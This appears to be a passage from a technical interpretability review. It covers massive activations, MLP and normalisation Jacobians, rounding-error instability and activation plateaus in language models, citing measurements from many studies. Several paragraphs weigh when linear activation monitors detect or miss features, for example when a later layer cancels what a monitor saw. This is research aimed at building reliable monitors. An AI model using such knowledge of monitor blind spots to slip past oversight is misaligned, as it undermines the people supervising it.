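Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences of web text through Llama 2 7B and compared the vector of gate inputs before and after Swish. For tokens with massive activations, Swish did not change the vector's direction or length much, so the quadratic approximation suits those tokens. Uₖ was exceptionally large only for the coordinates with massive activations, and only in the blocks that create or remove those activations. For these coordinates, one eigenvalue of Sₖ was orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The neurons responsible had unusually large output weights and nearly parallel input vectors p and q, so each neuron roughly squares a single inner product. The eigenvector r was nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, which would explain why they spike together in almost fixed ratios.

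In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the MLP block in layer 2 creates the massive activations, and the one in layer 31 cancels them with an output of the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates, so the residual stream carries the massive activations almost unchanged. In the four Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, one or two early MLP blocks also create the massive activations. Attention sometimes helps remove them, and in Qwen3 14B the last attention block removes them alone.

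The tokens involved are almost always the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produce massive activations when they come first. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to its vector in every text, which turns the vector towards r. Most other tokens have almost no component along r. The amplifier shows how sensitive an MLP block can be to small input changes, but it is weak evidence that the block is often this sensitive when processing the content of ordinary text.

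A linear monitor could probably predict these spikes despite their steepness. If a neuron's gate input is strongly positive at z, it is strongly negative at −z, where Swish returns almost zero and the quadratic formula fails. If the important neurons all have positive gate inputs on the same side, the output rises with r·z, so a threshold on r·z would detect the large values.

MLP blocks can produce massive activations without a multiplicative gate. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the MLP design. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU, which has a multiplicative gate, and 3,369 with GELU, which doesn't. Replacing each MLP block with a single linear layer reduced it to 688. According to Sun and colleagues, the linear version has to build up large values over several layers, while SwiGLU and GELU can produce them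 in one step.

### A test on smaller models

In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) tested this account on four models they had trained, with between 135 million and 2.56 billion parameters. Their detailed results on the amplifier come from a Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters and ten massive coordinates. They confirmed that these coordinates have unusually high gain. The largest eigenvalue of Sₖ had a median size of 2.19 for the massive coordinates, and it was larger for the massive coordinate in 99% of pairings with an ordinary one.

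They could not confirm that the massive coordinates share a distinctive direction. The median absolute cosine between the eigenvectors of massive coordinates was 0.53, against 0.46 for a matched set of ordinary coordinates. Both values are far above the roughly 0.02 expected for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so the eigenvectors overlap considerably in both groups, but only slightly more among the massive coordinates. This model is much smaller than Llama 2 7B and was trained on far less text, which may explain why the results differ between the two models.

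The largest eigenvalue is also less dominant here than in Llama 2 7B. The median ratio of that eigenvalue to the Frobenius norm of Sₖ was 0.39, so it accounts for only about 15% of the squared norm. That share is far larger than in a random matrix, but λ d cos²θ leaves out most of the quadratic form and is probably a rougher approximation in this model.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues keep the square in the formula, and a rough check using their numbers supports this. With λ = 2.19 and d = 2,048, the formula allows outputs of up to about 4,500 with the square, but only up to 99 without it. The largest activation in the model was 2,270, well above the lower limit.

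Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute later blocks' failure to cancel the massive activations to what they call read-blindness. They found that the matrices that take input from the residual stream give these coordinates relatively small weights, while the output matrices can still write to them. The blindness is only partial, since the median score for the MLP blocks of the 1.28-billion-parameter model is about 59% of the average squared weight, even in the layer where each coordinate's weights are weakest. After 2,300 training steps, read-blindness in the MLP blocks distinguished the coordinates that would later become massive, whereas amplifier gain did so only after 4,500. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this order does not establish cause.

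They also retrained the model with the gate and value matrices fixed at random orthogonal values, so these matrices could not learn read-blindness or an amplifier. The largest activation fell to 681, but 11 massive coordinates still appeared. They caution that part of the drop may come from having fewer trainable weights, although the model predicted text slightly better than before (perplexity 13.67, down from 14.21). The amplifier seems to explain much of the size of massive activations, but not why they occur.

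### Normalisation and the length of the stream vector

The sensitivity of a block to the residual stream also depends on the normalisation before it. RMSNorm without a learned scale is n(x) = √d x/‖x‖. A small change δ in x changes the length ‖x‖ by about x·δ/‖x‖, so the quotient rule gives

n(x + δ) − n(x) ≈ (√d/‖x‖) [δ − x(x·δ)/‖x‖²].

The expression in square brackets is δ without its component along x. The Jacobian is therefore

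Jₙ(x) = (√d/‖x‖) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

which removes any change along x and multiplies every perpendicular change by √d/‖x‖. At d = 4,096, a perpendicular change of length 1 becomes 2 if x has length 32, but 0.1 if x has length 640. A short stream vector makes the next block more sensitive, and a long one makes it less sensitive. Jaca and colleagues describe normalisation as a counterweight to the expansion in attention and MLP blocks. That is right when the stream vector has grown long, but when it is shorter than √d, normalisation adds to the expansion.

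This applies to changes of a fixed absolute size, such as the same steering vector added at two different layers. But a perpendicular change equal to 1% of the length of the stream vector x changes the normalised vector by 1%, however long x is.

Massive activations make the stream vector very long, so normalisation shrinks small changes in its other coordinates. For example, if one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 2,000 and the others are about 1, the vector's root mean square is about 31, and normalisation divides any small change in the other coordinates by that amount. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations differ before the layer 2 MLP block but have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another after it. A steep response in one block can thus leave later blocks almost insensitive to the rest of a token's vector.

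LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, so its scaling depends on the spread of a vector's entries rather than the vector's length. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the example of (100, 100, 100), a long vector whose entries have no spread. A looped transformer applies one block repeatedly. In each iteration of Buehlmaier's version, the model keeps a fraction of its previous state, feeds the original input back in and adds the block's contribution.

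Buehlmaier started from a state that further iterations leave unchanged, then scaled down the input to the normalisation by factors as small as 0.003. The spectral norm of the Jacobian of the block's contribution ranged from 0.24 to 981. This norm was roughly inversely proportional to the smallest spread of any token, as the formula predicts, and the product of the two stayed between 2.2 and 4.2. With the smallest inputs, perturbations grew up to 147-fold over the next eight iterations, but every perturbed run that Buehlmaier tested eventually returned to its original state.

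Unlike this model, an ordinary language model has separate, trained weights in each layer, keeps the whole of the previous stream vector and does not feed the input back in. It also has thousands of dimensions and usually RMSNorm, whereas Buehlmaier measured a block with random weights, 32 dimensions and LayerNorm, which included attention as well as an MLP. The inverse relation should carry over, since it follows from the normalisation, but the value of 981 required a spread of about 0.004. An ordinary stream vector is the sum of many block outputs and is unlikely to become that small. Even in the looped model, the spectral norm levelled off near 4 when Buehlmaier shrank only the state and left the added input at its normal size.

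Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) calculated how this affects sensitivity in untrained networks made only of MLP blocks. Each block adds an output of roughly constant size in a nearly perpendicular direction, so the length grows with the square root of the number of blocks. A later block's response to a fixed change shrinks by the same factor. Training can offset this by giving later blocks larger weights, so we can't tell from this calculation how sensitive the later blocks of a trained model are.

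### What the residual connection carries forward

With the residual connection, a small change δ before the block becomes δ + Rδ after it, where R is the Jacobian of the block's output with respect to x. As Jaca and colleagues note, the squared length of the result is

‖δ‖² + ‖Rδ‖² + 2δ·Rδ.

In a high-dimensional space, δ and the response Rδ are nearly perpendicular if their directions are unrelated, so the last term is close to zero. A response half as long as δ then makes the total change only 12% longer than δ.

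The residual connection also preserves the length of x, which normalisation discards. Suppose x grows by 10% without changing direction. The block's output y stays the same, because n(x) does. But the stream after the block is now 1.1x + y instead of x + y, which points in a different direction unless y is parallel to x. A change along x may therefore have no effect on one block's output and still affect the next block.

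This depends on where the normalisation sits. The original 2017 Transformer normalised the sum after each addition (post-norm), while most current language models normalise only the input to each block (pre-norm). *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, a 2026 paper, proves that the post-norm Jacobian lacks the identity matrix that is added in the pre-norm Jacobian. In a post-norm model, the original change also passes through the normalisation, which removes its component along the summed vector.

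Over a stack of L pre-norm blocks, the Jacobian is the product

(I + R_L) … (I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_L) + products of two or more R's.

The identity term is the original change, the sum adds up each block's direct response to it, and the products are later blocks' responses to earlier blocks' responses. Everett measured the first two terms in untrained networks of 384 blocks. The summed direct responses were 2.4 times as large as the original change with pre-norm and 14 times as large with post-norm.

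An MLP block's response to an input change can lie in a different direction from the change itself, so whether a linear monitor detects the response depends on the monitor's direction. If the two-neuron step takes its input t along a unit vector u and writes its output along a perpendicular unit vector v, then, ignoring normalisation, raising t from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the residual stream by 0.05u before the block and by 0.05u + v after it. The score of a monitor with direction u rises by 0.05 at both points, while the score of a monitor with direction v is unchanged before the block and rises by 1 after it.

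## Measured responses to very small perturbations in trained models

### The gain of the MLP block itself

Jaca and colleagues measured how strongly trained MLP blocks amplify small changes. They gave long prompts to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 dimensions, and computed each block's exact Jacobian at the inputs it received. The spectral norm was above 1 in every layer. The mean squared gain was above 1 in all but the first few layers and rose towards the end of the network. The results were qualitatively the same for Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. A few strongly amplified directions can raise both measures above 1, so these results don't establish how many directions a block amplifies.

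These gains are relative to the normalised vector z. RMSNorm without a learned scale divides small changes in the residual stream vector x by RMS(x), the root mean square of its entries, so

gain relative to x ≤ ‖J(z)‖₂ / RMS(x),

A block with a spectral norm of 3 therefore has a gain of at most 0.3 when RMS(x) is 10, but its gain may reach 30 when RMS(x) is 0.1. So even if the spectral norm is above 1 in every layer, the MLP blocks may barely respond to a small change in the stream, or may respond strongly.

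Attention also adds to the growth. Jaca and colleagues found that the Jacobians of the attention blocks, taken over the whole token sequence, also had spectral norms above 1 in every layer. We therefore can't attribute a perturbation's growth through the model to the MLP blocks alone.

### A small change followed through the layers

To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues slightly shifted a token's embedding in several directions and tracked the resulting difference in the residual stream. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The early growth fits the formula above, since residual stream vectors are usually shortest at the start of the network.

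In the middle layers, the size of the difference was proportional to r, the size of the original nudge, raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. For a nudge in a unit direction u, a linear map T gives

‖T(ru)‖ = r‖Tu‖,

which is an exponent of exactly 1. If the response came mainly from squared terms, the exponent would be 2. If the nudge pushed the activation over a steep step onto a flat region, making it larger would change nothing more, and the exponent would be close to 0. With the measured exponent, a nudge ten times as large produces a difference 9.84 times as large. At this scale the model behaves almost exactly as its Jacobian predicts, even though the change has passed through many nonlinear blocks.

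Output changes whose length is proportional to the size of the nudge don't prove linearity, since the function |t| at t = 0 also responds in exact proportion but has no derivative there. A random direction in 1,536 dimensions is also very unlikely to line up with a rare steep one. In their main experiments, Jaca and colleagues used tiny nudges, of sizes 0.00035 and 0.0004, chosen to keep the first generated token the same. The experiment is good evidence that an ordinary activation seldom sits right on the edge of a steep step, but it doesn't show how far away the nearest step is.

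The difference in the stream shrinks in the last layers, even though the MLP gains are highest there. A block with a high gain can shrink the difference if its response partly opposes the original change.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was absent at the start of training and appeared during pretraining. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly linearly with it. The next layer's Jacobian also showed that the layer cancelled changes along one set of directions one for one and reinforced changes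 along a smaller set.

These corrections may not be what shrinks the perturbation in the experiment by Jaca and colleagues. They are strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and Patrawala and colleagues did not find them in the Phi models they tested. Both attention and MLP blocks contribute to them. They still create a problem for monitors, because a monitor between two layers can correctly detect a feature that the next layer then removes, even if that layer's response is perfectly linear.

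### Do different inputs have similar Jacobians?

A nearly linear response around each input would be most useful to a monitor if the Jacobian were also similar across inputs, and there is some evidence that it is. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) found that the Jacobians of a whole transformer layer were strongly correlated across different activations that the model can reach. They therefore computed one Jacobian per layer, at an average activation, and used it to plan steering corrections for other inputs. Their method outperformed the other steering methods they tested on tasks such as reducing toxicity, which suggests that the approximation is good enough to be useful.

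A layer's Jacobian is I + R, where I is the identity matrix, which is the same for every input, and R comes from the layer's attention and MLP blocks. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* found that in the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the Frobenius norm of R was only about half that of the full Jacobian (a ratio of 0.518). At that ratio, two full Jacobians would have a cosine similarity of about 0.73 even if their R parts had nothing in common. The ratio was 0.963 in early layers, where the identity inflates the similarity much less. A high correlation between full Jacobians is therefore weaker evidence that R is stable in late layers than in early ones, and it doesn't show that the MLP's own Jacobian is stable in either. Comparing the R parts would be more informative, and comparing the MLP Jacobians would be better still.

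### How many directions reach the last layer

Even if every layer responds linearly to a small change, most directions of change may have little effect by the end of the network. To measure this, the researchers in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together and computed the effective rank of the product. If its singular values (the gains in its perpendicular principal directions) are σ₁, σ₂, …, then

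effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

If k of the singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. The more unequal the singular values are, the lower the effective rank.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was 6.7, out of a possible 4,096. For Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 out of 2,560. These results show that a random small change in an early layer produces a final change that lies mostly along a handful of directions. The researchers conclude that only about seven of Llama's input directions "survive end-to-end", which is too strong, because effective rank measures only relative sizes. If one direction had a gain of 1,000 and the other 4,095 had a gain of 1, the effective rank would be about 1.06, although no direction would shrink.

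Training produces this concentration. In OLMo 3 7B, for which the developers published checkpoints from throughout training, the effective rank of the product fell from about 326 before training to 42 at the end of pretraining. This is a factor of about eight, although the paper describes the final value as two orders of magnitude below initialisation. The true drop may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 singular values at each step, which capped the untrained model's measured effective rank at 512.

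### Were the Jacobians averages?

The researchers don't specify whether they got the 6.7 result by multiplying Jacobians from individual texts or each layer's mean Jacobian, and the difference matters. They very probably used the means, because they explicitly did so in a follow-up experiment, where the unmodified Llama product had a similar effective rank of 7.1.

A product of mean Jacobians may not describe the model's response to any particular text. Averaging can hide directions. If a layer's Jacobian is diag(1, 1) for half the texts and diag(1, −1) for the other half, each has rank 2, but their mean, diag(1, 0), has rank 1. Averaging can also add directions, since diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have rank 1 but their mean has rank 2. The number of important directions for a single text could therefore be higher or lower than 7. These directions could also differ between texts, in which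 case a monitor that uses a fixed direction would work poorly even if only seven mattered for each text.

The follow-up experiment tested what causes the low rank. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, in which case its gains are simply the sizes of its eigenvalues. The researchers split each layer's mean Jacobian into a normal part with the same eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder, removed the remainder and multiplied the layers together again:

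| Model | Effective rank as trained | Effective rank without the non-normal part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.5 | 314 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 |

The paper doesn't explain why OLMo's value is 55.5 here but 42 in the main analysis. Replacing the non-normal part in Llama with a random matrix of the same Frobenius norm raised the effective rank to about 216. So the low rank depends on how training arranged the non-normal part, not just on its norm.

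Another measurement suggests that multiplying the layers' spectral norms would greatly overestimate the gain of an ordinary trained model. In Llama, the 64 directions in which one layer's output is strongest had an average overlap of 0.016 with the 64 directions that the next layer amplifies most, the same as for random directions.

These measurements don't isolate the MLP, because the Jacobians cover whole layers, including attention. Each Jacobian also comes from a single token, so their product leaves out any change that reaches the final vector through another token. The product describes how a chain of average layers would transform one token's vector, which is quite different from how the model processes a sentence.

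### What happens at the scale of rounding error

The response is no longer nearly proportional when the steps are much smaller. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) moved the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B along a line in tiny steps and recorded the final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its next-token scores. They used 32-bit arithmetic and tested Llama on 100 prompts from each of two datasets and GPT-OSS on ten from each.

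Between most neighbouring steps, the output didn't change at all, so the median slope was exactly zero. The mean slope was between 260,000 and 8.8 million, because the output occasionally jumped and the researchers divided each jump by a tiny step. These flat stretches and sudden jumps come from the finite precision of computer arithmetic, not from the MLP nonlinearity described earlier.

A linear function also produces flat stretches and jumps when its input is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Near x = 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so if x moves in steps of 10⁻¹², its stored value stays the same for roughly 930 steps. When the stored value then changes, y = 600x jumps by 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, a slope of about 560,000 for that one step.

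The slope in this example is still 600, though, when averaged over a long sweep. Mean slopes in the millions require another source of error, which a transformer has because it rounds its intermediate results. Changing one stored number alters the rounding in later operations, and these errors can grow from layer to layer. Islam and colleagues describe an avalanche in the early layers, in which a tiny difference either disappears completely or grows rapidly.

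Several of their results suggest that the cause is rounding rather than the MLP's nonlinearity. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the singular values of the model's Jacobian ranged from 615 to almost zero, yet the smallest perturbation that changed the output was about 10⁻¹⁰ in nearly every direction. If gain determined this threshold, directions with larger singular values would have needed smaller perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.1, those directions did produce larger responses, as the Jacobian predicts.

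The step size at which the effect appeared also changed with the number format. It was larger in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, and much smaller in 64-bit arithmetic. If the effect came from the nonlinearity of the function the weights define, it should not shift in this way.

A single estimate of the gain in the steepest direction was above 900, while the true value was 615. Islam and colleagues got an estimate of about 600 by averaging over ten runs with a little added noise. Anyone who measures MLP sensitivity by finite differences could do the same, or use larger steps, before concluding that a block is unusually steep.

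These jumps are almost always negligible for a monitor. The largest change in the final hidden state that Islam and colleagues report over an entire sweep is 0.015, and in three of the four combinations of model and dataset the largest change was below 0.0004. If a monitor scores that vector by projecting it onto a direction of length 1, the score can't change by more than the vector does. Only a score already almost exactly at the threshold would cross it.

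### When a negligible change alters the text

Rounding can matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted an embedding until the top two tokens had nearly equal scores, then tested a grid of points around it at intervals of 10⁻¹⁰. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the region where each token ranked first was split into hundreds of fragments. No practical monitor, linear or not, could predict the top token here. But the tie was deliberate, and the experiment doesn't show how often ties this close occur in normal use.

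Jaca and colleagues compared pairs of runs whose prompts differed by a tiny perturbation. In about 90% of the pairs, the generated tokens were the same at first, and the hidden states sometimes moved closer together. Eventually one run generated a different token, which became part of the input to every later step, and the two runs then separated quickly.

This large behavioural effect from a very small change could occur without any MLP block being steep. The model always picked the token with the highest score, so a tiny change in the scores could switch the token abruptly. Attention also has to carry the change to later tokens, since an MLP block works on each token separately. When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the runs never separated.

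A monitor meant to predict whether a model will eventually produce a certain piece of text may fail because it reads the activation badly, or because the outcome depends on a choice between nearly equally likely tokens much later in the output. A nonlinear monitor on the same activation might fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

### Layers that change most and layers that cause errors

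So far, this section has used the size of a change as a proxy for its importance. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that change most are the ones that cause a model's mistakes. They ran five models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters on school maths problems containing typos, scanning errors, misplaced spaces and similar noise.

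Typos are small changes to a text, but they can change its activations substantially. With three kinds of typo, the final-layer cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted versions, averaged over tokens, ranged from about 0.98 down to 0.90. For vectors of equal length, that is a difference of 18% to 46% of their length, far more than in the experiments above. The Jacobian may not accurately predict the effect of changes this large.

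For each layer, Labiosa and colleagues measured how far the noise moved the activation. To test whether restoring the original computation at that layer helped, they reran the corrupted problem with the clean activation substituted there (activation patching) and counted how many wrong answers became right. In Llama 3 8B, the noise moved activations most in the late layers, but patching corrected the most answers at layer 1 and remained useful up to layer 8. The two measures were negatively correlated across layers, with rank correlations of −0.72 in Llama 3 8B and −0.88 in Phi-3.5.

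For Llama, this is roughly what one would expect of an error that starts early and grows. The error is largest at the end, but by then it has already affected many layers. The Phi-3.5 result is harder to interpret, because Labiosa and colleagues describe both the movement and the benefit of patching as high in the model's early layers, which would suggest a positive correlation.

The evidence is also limited. In the other three models, the correlations were −0.75, 0.03 and 0.39, but the researchers treated these results as exploratory because patching every layer at once fixed fewer than 80% of the failures. Neighbouring layers resemble each other so closely that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. Like the composed Jacobians, the measurements cover whole layers, so we can't tell from them which errors, if any, come from MLP blocks.

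Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the errors by training small add-on modules at different depths. Modules in the early and middle layers usually made the models worse. In Qwen2.5 7B, modules in layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy on corrupted problems by 7.8 percentage points, while modules in the last four layers barely changed it. The early modules also changed the processing of clean text, and this disturbance persisted through every later layer. Restoring the exact clean activation at an early layer can therefore help even where a trained module makes the model worse.

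A larger change in activations need not mean more errors, and perhaps the clearest evidence is a comparison between models. With the three kinds of typo, Llama 3 8B's final activations moved about four to five times as far as Phi-3.5's, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. Yet Llama still correctly answered 87–90% of the problems it had got right without typos, compared with only 60–72% for Phi-3.5.

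Within a model, the size of the change partly predicted which problems the noise caused the model to get wrong. In the last layers of Phi-3.5, the change was larger for these problems than for the others, by about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most types of noise. If both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a monitor based on the size of the change would have an AUROC of about 0.61 to 0.66. In the first 15 layers, the difference was close to zero for most types of noise, so such a monitor would do little better than chance.

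## Flat regions and sharp boundaries under larger perturbations

A very small perturbation shows how a model responds near one activation. To see how it responds further away, researchers move the activation in small steps until it matches another activation, and record how the model's output changes at each step.

### The interpolation experiment

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) uses pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The most likely next token in the small model Qwen2-0.5B is "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the activations for the two prompts differ only at the last token.

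The researchers run both prompts and save the last token's residual stream vector after the first layer. Call these vectors a and b. For 50 values of α from 0 to 1, they compute the mixture

x(α) = a + α(b − a),

put it into the first run in place of a, and let the remaining layers process it. Let y(α) be the last token's vector after the final layer. The relative distance

‖y(α) − y(0)‖ / ‖y(1) − y(0)‖

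starts at 0 and ends at 1. In a linear network it equals α, so the graph is a straight line.

For the two prompts about the house, the curve stays low at first, jumps somewhere in the middle and then stays nearly level until the end. The level stretches are activation plateaus, regions where moving the activation barely changes the model's later activations or output. The jump marks a plateau boundary, a narrow zone where a small move changes the output greatly.

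The mixing itself bends the curve a little. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, their midpoint is only 71% as long, and the direction of x(α) turns twice as fast there as at the ends. Mixtures keep nearly their full length only if a and b already point in similar directions, though Janiak and colleagues expect most mixtures to keep it because the space has so many dimensions. The distortion is too small to explain the plateaus. The sharpest curves have slopes above 10, and Janiak and colleagues got nearly straight lines from the same mixing in untrained models.

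*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, gives a formal definition of a plateau. For an activation a and a radius r, consider the set of all activations whose outputs lie within r of the output for a. The plateau of a is the connected part of this set that contains a. A larger r gives a larger plateau, so a plateau's size means little without the radius. By this definition, every activation of any continuous network has a plateau, even if the network is linear. Trained transformers are unusual in the shape of their response, which is flat over a long distance and then steep.

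### First results on GPT-2 and on larger models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported plateaus in GPT-2 small. They rotated activations in random directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. When they started from an activation from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves a vector by 68% of its length. The predictions changed as soon as the rotation began if the starting point was instead a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The plateaus therefore surround the activations the model normally produces. Heimersheim cautions that the result may show little more than that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations.

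Janiak and colleagues extended the work to five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The passages in each pair had different contexts, so the run at α = 1 combined the first passage's context with the second passage's last token and would not occur with real text.

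Not every pair of prompts crosses a boundary. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve in Qwen2-0.5B was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a plateau and that plateaus follow differences in meaning. Their larger test supports this less than it seems to. The pairs with the straightest curves always shared their last token, but many had nothing else in common. In one such pair, the prompts ended with "the old man down the path a" and "to keep from reading a". After a single layer, a token's vector probably still reflects mainly the token itself, so these pairs may have had straight curves simply because the vectors a and b were close together.

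### Tracing plateaus to the MLP blocks

Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim looked for the source of the plateaus in October 2025, using GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They rotated the activation from a towards b and changed its length gradually, which avoids the shortening at the midpoint. Their relative distance was

‖y − y(0)‖ / (‖y − y(0)‖ + ‖y − y(1)‖).

A value of 0.02 means that the output is 49 times as far from the second endpoint as from the first. A value of 0.5 means only that the output is equally far from both, so it could move a long way without changing the value.

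First, they recorded the curve after every layer. Each layer flattened the ends and steepened the middle a little more. They then recorded only at the last layer and varied where they inserted the mixture, and earlier insertion gave sharper curves. Finally, they kept the number of layers between insertion and recording constant. Late layers also sharpened the curve, but less than early ones.

Many mild layers can combine to make a steep boundary. Suppose each layer takes an activation at position t on the line between two plateaus and moves it to

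c(t) = ReLU(2t − 0.5) − ReLU(2t − 1.5).

This function is 0 below t = 0.25 and 1 above t = 0.75, with a slope of 2 in between. Applying it repeatedly pushes nearly every starting point to one end or the other:

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
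| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |

No layer here has a gain above 2, but the combined gain at the midpoint is 8 after three layers and 1,024 after ten. A sharp boundary in the final output therefore does not prove that any single MLP block is very steep.

To separate the effects of attention and MLP blocks, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one kind at a time. They first replaced the output of every attention block with its average over all the interpolation steps, so that only the MLP blocks could respond to the perturbation. The curves hardly changed. When they froze the MLP blocks instead, the plateaus disappeared.

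The first of these results is more informative, because it shows that MLP blocks can produce plateaus on their own. The second is less surprising. With the MLP outputs fixed, the stream can change only through the inserted mixture and the attention blocks' responses to it, so any plateau would have to come from attention. Attention could in principle produce one, because the softmax that turns attention scores into weights changes little when one score is far above the other. If one of two scores rises from 5 below the other to 5 above it, its weight goes from 0.007 to 0.993, with most of the change in the middle. But attention has little opportunity to respond in this experiment, since the vectors of all earlier tokens stay the same. Freezing attention might matter more if the changed token were in the middle of a text, where it could affect many later tokens through attention.

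Normalisation could also contribute to the plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, the residual stream vector gets shorter near the boundary, which makes the next block more sensitive. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the experiment on a version of the model that other researchers had briefly retrained after replacing LayerNorm with a linear operation. The curves were almost identical, so plateaus can exist without LayerNorm. LayerNorm may still contribute to them in the ordinary model, because other components could have compensated for its removal during the retraining.

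They also computed the Jacobian of each MLP block at each step. Its Frobenius norm, and therefore its root-mean-square gain, rose sharply at the boundary, where the downstream activations also changed most per step. The peak was narrower in deeper layers, partly because the earlier layers had already pulled most of the mixtures towards the two ends, leaving few near the boundary. The researchers acknowledge that the gain in the direction the activation moves would be a better test. The peak is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show how much of the jump it accounts for.

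The researchers studied GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and concentrated on prompt pairs that show a plateau. Their experiments are good evidence about how plateaus arise in that model, but they don't show how common plateaus are.

### Plateaus and polytopes

A ReLU neuron has a flat boundary in its input space, and is on at one side and off at the other. Together, the neurons of a ReLU network made only of MLP layers divide the network's input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. No neuron switches on or off within a polytope, so the network computes a single linear map plus a constant there. The two-neuron step, for example, has three polytopes.

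*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) labels each polytope with a list of ones and zeros showing which neurons are on. Two polytopes that share a side usually differ in only one neuron, so the network can process activations in much the same way across a group of neighbouring polytopes.

Black and colleagues expected a network to put more polytope boundaries between activations with different meanings. To measure boundary density in an image classifier, they counted the neurons that differed between two activations and divided by the distance between the activations. The density was slightly but significantly higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class, and the difference was more reliable in later layers. Another prediction held only in part, because when they scaled an activation up until the predicted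 class changed, the change often occurred where boundaries were sparse.

Shinkle and Heimersheim similarly counted the neurons that switched on or off along their interpolation. GELU has no exact corner, so they treated a neuron as on when its output was positive. In most layers, the number of switches per unit of movement in the MLP's input rose moderately at the plateau boundary. It did not rise for the prompt pair without a plateau. More switches per unit of distance lets the Jacobian change more over that distance, which is consistent with a boundary built from many small contributions.

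A plateau is probably much larger than a polytope. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had different signs at the two ends of an interpolation, although the output typically jumped only once. They conclude that each plateau contains many polytopes, but the count doesn't quite establish this because it compares only the two ends. Along the interpolation, the last layer's activation stays near its value at one end, jumps, and then stays near its value at the other, so most of those gates could have switched during the jump. The step-by-step count in GPT-2 Large is better suited to the question.

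### Do newer models have plateaus?

In 2024, Janiak and colleagues reported similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but named Gemma as an exception. Two later studies, however, found a suppressed response to small perturbations in Gemma 2 9B. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) also found it in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. The study rotated activations at an early layer and measured how far the second-to-last layer's activations moved. In Gemma, the initial flat stretch was more pronounced for perturbations at layer 2 than at layer 8, which matches the layer-by-layer sharpening in GPT-2 Large.

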